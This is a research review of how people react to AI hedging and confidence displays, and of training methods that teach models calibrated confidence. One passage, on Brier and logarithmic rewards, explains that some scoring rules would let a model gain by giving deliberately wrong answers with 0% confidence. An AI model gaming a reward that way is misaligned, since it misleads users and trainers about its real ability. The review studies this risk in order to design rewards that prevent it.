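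Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that chooses its wording according to its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as a "not sure" answer when that confidence was low. Those ratings were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the models' ordinary explanations. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer, even when they correctly suspected that the model was wrong.

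This question should produce a steady rise, because "somewhat sure" means a lower chance of being right than "sure". The experiment shows that people understand the order of the phrases, but it doesn't show which assistant they would prefer to work with. A user may well prefer one that admits some doubt.

Argot and fellow students at Aalborg University came closer to asking about the assistant itself. In their experiment, 24 people answered trivia questions with a chatbot and rated it as more competent when it sounded certain. The study was small and tested only two levels of certainty, but its result is consistent with that of the larger one.

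### When users learn whether the answer was right

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested what happens to trust when people learn the truth. Their 5,151 participants were American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of six displays:

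- no indicator
- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence display at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and answers with a low-confidence display at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Both averages were well above the midpoint of the scale. Warren and colleagues write that high confidence generally improved initial trust as well, but the direct comparison of high and low confidence that they report from before people learned the truth is for perceived accuracy.

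The way confidence was displayed made little difference to trust. Trust was highest with confidence labels and lowest with percentages, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between displays were no longer significant, while the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew to 1.9 standard deviations, about 15 times the largest earlier difference between displays.

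Errors reduced trust more when the display showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 points after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious displays may be preferable for this reason.

A confident error probably carries some extra penalty in trust, although it is small compared with the penalty for any error. Part of the larger fall may only reflect a higher starting point. If a confident display raises trust by a tenth of a point at first and everyone ends up at the same level, trust falls by an extra tenth of a point, but users end up no more distrustful than after a hedged error. However, a higher starting point should add equally to the fall after right and wrong answers, and the effect of the confidence level differed between the two (p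 = 0.025).

In separate interviews with the researchers, eight people expected the penalty to be severe. A 17-year-old said that a wrong answer given with high confidence would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI. Several said they would forgive a wrong answer more easily if it had come with a warning. The experiment found a much milder reaction, and people in interviews can overstate how strongly they would react.

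The interviewees also disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Two people can therefore give "85% confident" the same trust rating while believing different things about the answer, and an average rating doesn't show that difference.

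A smaller study likewise found that accuracy mattered more than tone, which had little influence on participants. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 invented exchanges with a medical chatbot. On a seven-point scale, they trusted inaccurate advice roughly two points less than accurate advice, although nobody told them which was which.

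That result is weaker evidence about hedging than it seems, because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was meant to be tentative. If they did not notice the hedges, the study cannot show how hedges affect readers. The exchanges also differed in accuracy, tone and disclaimers at the same time, and everyone saw them in the same order, so Denecke and Gabarron treat their findings as exploratory.

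### Does trust peak at medium hedging in any other study?

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers that varied how an AI system communicates confidence. They had an average of 151 participants. None of the experiments described so far repeats the Codenames design.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large test of the three levels. They showed 800 people an image and a short text describing a situation, then a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and the model's reasoning. The reasoning used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", moderate words such as "likely" and "suggests", or confident ones such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Each person saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they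 would trust the system to make similar judgements.

Tone had no significant effect on trust or agreement. On the seven-point trust scale, the estimated difference between confident and moderate wording was 0.00. With about 267 people for each tone, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. The Codenames experiment needed a difference more than twice as large for the same chance of detection, so this experiment should have detected an advantage of that size.

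Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, by enough to lower a 50% chance of reporting one to about 38%. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the estimate also covers examples with sound reasoning, so people may have reported fewer errors whether or not there were any. The effect of tone did not show up in trust ratings.

| | Levels of hedging | What people judged or did | Result |
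|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Low, medium, high | Trust and satisfaction, after playing a game | Medium highest |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Low, medium, high | Chance that one answer is right | Low highest, then medium |
| Park and colleagues | Low, medium, high | Trust in the system for similar judgements | No significant difference |
| Kim and colleagues | None, high | Agreement, and willingness to use the system | Lower with first-person hedges |
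| Warren and colleagues | High or low displayed confidence | Accuracy of one answer | Slightly higher with high confidence |

The results in the first two rows can both be true. Suppose people take "sure" to mean an 80% chance of being right, "somewhat sure" 60% and "not sure" 40%. Their confidence in a single answer then rises steadily as the wording becomes more certain, as Steyvers and colleagues found. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, "somewhat sure" matches its accuracy, while the other two wordings are off by 20 points. Users who care about that match would trust the "somewhat sure" assistant most.

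This explanation works only if the assistant is right about as often as its medium hedges imply, whereas Xu and colleagues found that medium hedging did best regardless of the model's accuracy. The explanation also assumes that users keep track of how often the assistant is right. But Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer and its outcome, and Park and colleagues' participants judged a single verdict on a moral question, which may have no agreed right answer.

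There is good evidence that medium hedging earns more trust than high hedging. "Not sure" lowered confidence in individual answers, and repeated first-person hedges made people less willing to use a system. The claim that medium hedging also earns more trust than low hedging is based on the Codenames experiment, and a study with five times as many people found no such difference. The tasks differ too much for either study to refute the other, but designers have little reason to expect the Codenames result to hold for ordinary questions and answers.

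The Codenames experiment may not have included plain statements, but a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues did. It found that American users relied heavily on a model's answers whether its confidence was explicit, as in "I'm certain", or only implied by a plain statement.

### Do people react to hedges in the same way in other languages?

Most of these experiments recruited only Americans. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou compared English with French, German and Japanese in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of the three other languages and gave each person 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language.

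Participants saw only the opening of the model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. The openings were weak, moderate, strong or plain. Participants therefore had to decide from the wording and their own sense of how hard the question was.

In English, people relied less on a model when it hedged, and they relied on plain openings even more than on emphatic ones, so there was no sign that they relied most on moderate hedges. Weak and moderate phrases had much the same effect in French and German as in English. But Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of phrase, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them as a sign of doubt.

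They then combined people's reliance with the error rates of models from 2024. The last row multiplies the first two.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic openings that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Emphatic answers both wrong and relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

By this estimate, a Japanese reader is more than one and a half times as likely as an English reader to accept a wrong emphatic answer. The English figure averages all three groups of bilinguals, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people instead of the languages. Comparing the same person's reliance in each language avoids this problem, and it also showed greater reliance in Japanese. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the error rates are out of date, but readers' habits change more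 slowly.

These results seem to conflict with those of Terranova and colleagues, whose Japanese annotators read less confidence into the strongest phrases than speakers of most other languages did. But Terranova and colleagues asked what probability the model's wording conveyed, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would rely on the answer. A reader who considers hedging polite can recognise that a phrase sounds unsure and still accept the answer. However, both samples were small.

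Phrases expressing moderate certainty varied least between languages. Terranova and colleagues compared seven languages and found significant differences for only two of the 21 language pairs at the moderate level, compared with eight at the high level and ten at the lowest. If that holds in larger samples, moderate phrases are the easiest to translate without changing how sure they sound. People might still act on them differently, since Japanese speakers relied more on moderate phrases in Japanese than in English.

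In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do gave students in Hanoi, Vietnam, a reading question with a wrong answer written by Claude, and found no benefit from hedging. Of the 49 students who saw an assertive version, 35% chose Claude's answer, compared with 40% of the 30 who saw a hesitant version. Nguyen and Do suggest that hesitation may have made the model seem more credible, but groups of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 31 percentage points or more. The result is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction, including a drop in agreement as large as the one Kim and colleagues found among Americans.

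## Does a hedge that raises trust also help people rely on a model correctly?

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a user has time to check 40. Any answer the user checks ends up right 75% of the time, close to the 74% that people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues achieved with web search and no AI.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a user who checks 40 of the answers ends up with 30 of those right. If the model puts the same medium hedge on every answer, the user has no reason to check one before another and picks 40 at random. Of the 60 unchecked answers, 42 are right, so the user ends with 72 right answers. If the model instead states 60 answers firmly, 57 of them right, and hedges the other 40 heavily, 13 of them right, the user checks the 40 hedged answers, keeps the rest, and ends with 87 right.

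Both models give the same answers. If medium hedging earns the most trust, as Xu and colleagues found, users may trust the uniformly hedged model more, even though they end up with 15 more right answers when they use the other one.

Doubtful answers are probably harder to check than others, which would reduce the advantage. But the user still ends up with more than 72 right answers if more than 15 of the 40 are right after checking.

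A bigger problem is that few models sort their answers into firm and doubtful this well. In the table, the split stays at 60 firm answers and 40 doubtful ones, and only the number of errors among the doubtful ones changes.

| Firm answers that are right | Doubtful answers that are right | AUROC | Right after checking the doubtful 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 of 60 | 13 of 40 | 0.86 | 87 |
| 51 of 60 | 19 of 40 | 0.71 | 81 |
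| 45 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 0.57 | 75 |
| 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 0.50 | 72 |

Yona, Geva and Matias consider an AUROC of 0.71 typical for factual questions, so a model that fully expressed its internal confidence in words might give the user nine extra right answers. Sadi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.56 for unprompted hedges, which corresponds to two or three extra right answers.

### Should designers aim for trust?

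The case against it starts from Xu and colleagues' finding that medium hedging did best whatever the model's accuracy. If a choice of wording makes people trust a poor model more, it makes that model more persuasive without making it any better. The effect on the user's results is

change in right answers = d × (a − f)

where d is the number of extra answers the user accepts because of the wording, a is the share of those that are right, and f is the share the user would otherwise have got right. Someone who gets 50% right unaided and accepts 20 more answers gains four right answers if the model is right 70% of the time, and loses four if it is right 30% of the time. A trust questionnaire would record the same improvement in both cases.

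When they introduced their experiment, Kim and colleagues similarly warned that expressions of uncertainty could increase overreliance if they make a system seem more trustworthy than it is.

But a tool can't help people who have stopped using it. In the example, suppose the questions are yes-or-no and a user gives up on the model. That user can still look up 40 answers, getting 30 right, and guess the other 60, getting another 30 right. The total of 60 is well below the 72 right answers a user gets with the uniformly hedged model. So if heavy hedges drive people away and medium ones don't, a pleasant tone has value. Even so, the well-sorted hedges produce more right answers on average unless more than about 55% of users give up.

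Users also have to tolerate a hedge before they can act on it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites an experiment in which a programming assistant marked code that users would probably need to edit. Some participants were confused about why it was "highlighting its own mistakes" and thought it should not show them at all. Do and Geyer argue that users may lose trust in systems that signal doubt and eventually stop using them.

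Their own experiment tested removing the doubtful material instead. They gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the individual facts were wrong. Participants judged whether statements about the person were correct, and could check the linked Wikipedia article.

| What happened to the false facts | Trust in the system (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
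| Left in, unmarked | 3.22 | 78% |
| Left in, highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Replaced with something vaguer | 3.87 | 90% |

A fifth group, which saw the true facts highlighted, scored about the same as the group with no marking. Removing or blurring the false facts raised trust significantly compared with leaving them in, and led to better judgements than highlighting them. Highlighting the false facts appeared to do harm (66% compared with 78%), but the difference was not significant.

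Trust and good judgement rose together here because the answers had become more accurate. Human annotators had identified the errors, so the edited biographies contained no known false facts. A real system would miss some errors and remove some true facts. The blurred version was also less informative. For example, it replaced a man's move to Paris in 1950 with a move "to another country in the 1950s". The experiment gives little reason to worry about losing users, since the groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted to use the system.

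The reply therefore justifies wording hedges so that users readily accept them, but not hedging every answer equally. A model can hedge politely and still hedge only the answers it is likely to get wrong.

### What happens after a confident error?

A confidence signal that separates right answers from wrong ones helps users only while they believe it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a good signal fails briefly. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth. The researchers measured trust by the size of the bet.

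The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Anyone who accepted the answers with confidence above 45% and rejected the rest would therefore judge about 91% of all answers correctly. The control group judged 89% correctly.

For two other groups, the AI departed from this pattern on questions 11 to 15. It gave one group five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and gave the other group five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. It then returned to the pattern for the remaining 45 questions.

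The group that saw confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged only 78% of the answers correctly. After the errors, it earned 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2. Correct answers expressed with doubt affected bets much less but reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents. Measuring trust alone would therefore have understated the harm from excessive doubt.

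The lower bets were a mistake only because the AI became reliable again, which participants had no way of knowing. Losing trust was a reasonable reaction to the misleading percentages, and caution would have been right if the AI had kept making confident errors.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by half a cent, which was not significant, and five lowered them by 1.4 cents. After nine errors, participants earned 2.9 cents per question, compared with 5.3 cents for those who had seen none. They relearned how to read the percentages, judging 72% of the answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after it, but their bets hardly rose.

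Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A chatbot that makes confident errors about obscure people or recent events could therefore lead users to doubt it on subjects it usually gets right.

Warren and colleagues found a much smaller penalty for confident errors, but their participants saw only one answer. People also report milder effects from everyday use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Of the users, 49% said invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of an invented answer.

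In everyday use, errors are spread out, and many go unnoticed because users aren't told after each answer whether it was right. About one in ten respondents said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Users like this decide when to rely on the model partly by how much an error would matter, but this doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

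Trust and correct reliance can also improve together. The most direct evidence is a 2023 experiment by Radensky and colleagues, summarised by Kim and colleagues, on a music recommendation chatbot that showed its confidence through wording and colour. Of the patterns tested, accurate confidence signals raised trust the most and did not encourage overreliance, although users could still rely on the chatbot too little. A poor song recommendation does the listener little harm, however, so people may respond differently to medical or legal advice.

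### Do uncertainty cues lead people to check the right things?

A display of uncertainty can make users check a model's answers less, whereas the 100-answer example assumes that they check what the model marks as doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang showed people a model's answers to medical questions, with links to sources and a search panel beside them. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. A third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw no sign of uncertainty.

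People who saw the diagram clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without cues. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%. They agreed with the model about as often as the group without cues, and their final answers were no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a check in place of outside sources.

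The diagram mainly reduced searches on questions the model got right, much as the sorted hedges do in the example. People who saw it searched on 33.9% of the questions the model got wrong and only 15.7% of those it got right, while the group without cues showed no significant difference. Yet accuracy did not improve. The researchers had chosen hard questions, and many participants who checked still failed to find the error. Less checking does more harm when a search would have revealed the right answer.

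Shading doubtful words, by contrast, raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, again without making final answers more accurate. The researchers think such cues reassure people about individual parts of an answer, and readers may well take unshaded words as approved. All of these cues were percentages or colours, so the results may not apply to hedges written into a sentence.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limited how much people could check, as in the example. Eighteen people each reviewed two long model answers and could check only five items in each. With one answer, they saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. With the other, they used the U-Lens tool, which marks specific doubtful details, ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check.

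| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Verdicts on checked items that were correct | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |

The differences in wasted checks and time were significant, but the difference in correct verdicts was not. Both displays used the same method to estimate whether a sentence was supported, so much of the improvement probably came from showing people a short, ordered list of specific doubts instead of a label on everything. People chose better what to check, but they did not clearly get better at judging what they checked. The same happened with the medical questions.

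When hedges separate doubtful answers from reliable ones well, people stop checking the answers without hedges. One participant said of an error in a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". In the 100-answer example, a user who checks only the hedged answers misses the three errors among the firm ones. If those three concern a drug dose or a legal deadline, they could matter more than the 27 errors among the hedged answers.

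Outside experiments, the link between hedges and checking looks weak. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined what users wrote after an answer in about 490,000 real exchanges. When users responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Of 11 answer features, only expressions of uncertainty were linked more closely to requests for evidence or confirmation than to disputes, and the difference was small. The records don't include anything users looked up elsewhere. Models may also hedge most in answers that users would have questioned anyway.

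### What does it cost to hedge everything?

In the well-sorted case, the model hedges 27 of its 30 wrong answers and 13 of its 70 right ones, so a hedged answer has a 67.5% chance of being wrong. If the model became more cautious and also hedged 30 of the right answers it used to state firmly, it would still hedge the same 27 wrong answers, but they would make up only 39% of its 70 hedged answers.

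The user can still check only 40, but now has to pick them at random from 70, and ends with about 75 right answers on average, down from 87. The extra hedges remove more than three quarters of the benefit of sorting, even though each one might seem harmless.

When hedges are everywhere, users can start to ignore them. In the example, a user who ignores them and checks nothing accepts all 30 errors. The U-Lens study found signs of this. Participants complained that the sentence labels often marked too many sentences and left them to decide where to start. U-Lens itself gave more explanation than some people wanted, and one said, "if I feel there is too much, I just will not read it". Rathi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Japanese readers' reliance on hedged answers.

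The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is an extreme case, since it applies equally to every answer. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The survey doesn't show what they would have done without the notice, but clearly a lot of output goes unchecked even with it.

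Other users take every hedge seriously and reject answers that were right. This kind of harm lasted in the betting game, where participants who had seen right answers marked as doubtful kept earning less even after the percentages became informative again. Unlimited time for checking would not solve the problem either. If the user in the example checked all 100 answers and got 75% of them right, they would end up with 75 right answers, 12 fewer than if they had checked only the 40 doubtful ones. The firm answers were already right 95% of the time, so an imperfect check would replace more right answers than wrong ones. Real users would often keep a right answer after checking it, so they would lose fewer, but they would still have checked 60 firm answers that contained only three errors.

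## How can models be made to hedge in proportion to what they know?

Checking hedged answers helps only if the model hedges where it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for something like this in their public documents on how their models should behave. Researchers have also tried to train this behavior directly, mostly by having models state their confidence as a percentage, since a number is easier to score than a phrase.

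### What developers ask for

In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. The open reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, so training a chatbot with such a model would push it away from OpenAI's ranking.

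The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The recommended answer says that there are many possible causes, names a typical one and explains when to see a doctor. The unacceptable answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension." OpenAI also asks for a short disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions. Saying that there are many possible causes matches the answer's confidence to the evidence. The disclaimer depends only on the subject, so it can't help a user tell a sound medical answer from a doubtful one.

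OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the guidance around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, care, includes doing work people can rely on.

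In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence and reasoning. Anthropic says it sets a high standard of honesty partly because people increasingly need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them. It also says that people's trust in AI should depend on whether the AI deserves it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

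Both companies therefore ask for accurate statements of confidence rather than wording that raises trust regardless of the model's accuracy. They hope that justified trust will follow. Being truthful about one's uncertainty is closer to faithfulness, which means matching words to the model's own confidence, than to calibration. Anthropic's word, "calibrated", sets a harder standard because it requires stated confidence to match how often the model is right.

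Models don't always follow instructions about when to hedge. When Tao and colleagues told models to hedge if uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges improved greatly, but GPT-5's barely changed.

### A reward for stating the right number

Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as most tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

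reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is the outcome (1 or 0), and the part subtracted is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c²

To find the best confidence to state, one takes the derivative with respect to c:

2p(1 − c) − 2(1 − p)c = 2(p − c)

The average reward is greatest when the stated confidence, c, equals the answer's chance of being right, p, because it rises as c increases to p and falls after that. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%.

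The reward must also encourage correct answers. Substituting p for c in the average reward gives p², which rises with p, so a model that states its confidence honestly earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage this.

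Other scoring rules can fail in the same way. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would earn more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with scoring rules whose penalty is bounded, such as the Brier score.

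This reward doesn't train a model to decline to answer, because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence. The model still guesses, but the reward encourages it to say when it is guessing.

### Results inside and outside the training data

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets it had not trained on, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

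| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the usual reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the error rate on both kinds of test, and the AUROC is at chance. A model gets these figures when it states 100% confidence every time. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point.

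Much of that gain came from lowering the model's overall confidence. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 with the usual reward to 0.21 with the new one. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.235, so varying confidence from answer to answer accounts for only about 0.025 of the 0.16 improvement.

On the six other sets, training with the new reward halved the model's error, while training with the usual reward increased it. Even with the new reward, the stated percentages were still off by 21 points on average. Damani and colleagues also looked at questions with only one right answer, where a model's confidence in its different answers should total no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar sets, so the model could still be confident in two answers that contradicted each other.

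The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. When they asked the model trained with the usual reward to write an analysis, its ECE was 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 elsewhere.

A second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave a similar result. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 with the usual reward to 0.10, and on other subjects it fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The researchers also tried showing the model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, before the main training. This gave the best calibration on other subjects (an ECE of 0.18), but lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

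The derivation assumes that the model can determine its chance of success, p. Damani and colleagues note that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, so p can only describe the uncertainty of someone with limited information. Yax and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar kinds of question, models tend to miss errors that they make consistently. If half of the answers that a model repeats consistently are right, and it can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, the reward trains it to state 50% for all of them.

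### Why models keep using the same few numbers

A model can learn only from the confidence levels it tries. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three recent open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their confidence in wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as their confidence in right ones.

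They proved that this clustering slows the training. Let π(i) be the probability that the model states confidence value i, u(i) the average reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all the values the model states. The training step then changes the model's preference for value i in proportion to

π(i) × (u(i) − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. If it states each half the time, training pushes it towards 30% with a strength of 0.106. If it states 30% only once in a hundred attempts, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, even though 30% is still better than 95% by the same amount. In practice, training compares a handful of attempts at each question, and if all of them state 95%, there is no lower number to reward.

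After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B still lowered its confidence too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reward training starts. They had the model attempt each training question 50 times and gave each attempt a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right attempt gets a target of 65% and a wrong one 15%. Across all attempts at the question, the targets still average 30%, so they remain calibrated while being higher for right attempts. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers then picked equal numbers of attempts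 for each target value. The model learned from its wrong attempts to state low confidence, without learning to copy their reasoning.

The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets on other subjects, mostly factual questions and reading.

| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
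| Usual reward | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| Preparation, then the same reward | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues report that discrimination did not improve while they trained the model with the Brier penalty, but its AUROC on the mathematics tests was ten points higher than before training. Clustered confidence therefore seems to limit how much the model can learn from the reward, but not prevent learning altogether. The preparation also improved ECE and AUROC with all four other training methods they tried.

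On subjects outside the training data, the best version's confidence was still off by 18 points on average, close to the 21 that Damani and colleagues found with a different model. When a user asks such a model about an obscure person, its confidence is likely to be much less accurate than its results in mathematics suggest.

### A planned experiment that failed

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence more accurately without using a scoring rule. Before training, the model stated nearly maximum confidence for almost every trivia answer. Cacioli publicly registered his plan beforehand, including the result that would make him stop. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli used the number of correct answers to set the confidence it should learn to state for that question, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten.

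The plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that it would not learn wrong answers. Nearly all of these questions had a target of 95%, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence and learned to state 95% regardless. The plan called for stopping after this result, but Cacioli went on to train on all 2,000 questions, which he describes as exploratory.

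| 1,000 new trivia questions | Before training | As planned | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Answers with nearly maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

A control model trained on the same answers, but with the confidence targets shuffled among them, had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from practice in writing percentages.

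The rescued model stated only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%, so both levels were off by more than 17 points. A developer could replace them with 22% and 77%, at least for similar questions. Accuracy fell by over seven points with or without the filter, so learning from wrong answers probably wasn't the main cause.

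Cacioli presents the result as compressing the consistency of ten answers into one stated percentage, with a loss of about 22.5% from the ten-answer signal's AUROC of 0.999. But that signal is a count of how many of the ten answers were right, which requires knowing the right answer. A model therefore couldn't reach 0.999 by comparing its own answers, and the trained model may have lost less than the comparison suggests.

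Like the scoring-rule reward, the method needs questions with known answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that the training did not include, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but training also changed the format of the answers. Cacioli regards the gain as suggestive until someone replicates it.

### From a number to a phrase

A model trained to state its confidence as a percentage still needs a way to express it in an ordinary answer. One method is to have people rate how confident many phrases sound, then choose the phrase whose average rating is closest to the model's calibrated number. With the ratings that Tao and colleagues collected, a model that is 62% sure would write "I would say". The phrase also needs to fit the reason for the model's doubt. For 70%, the closest of the phrases they print is "The general consensus is that", which makes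 a claim about other people's opinions that may be false.

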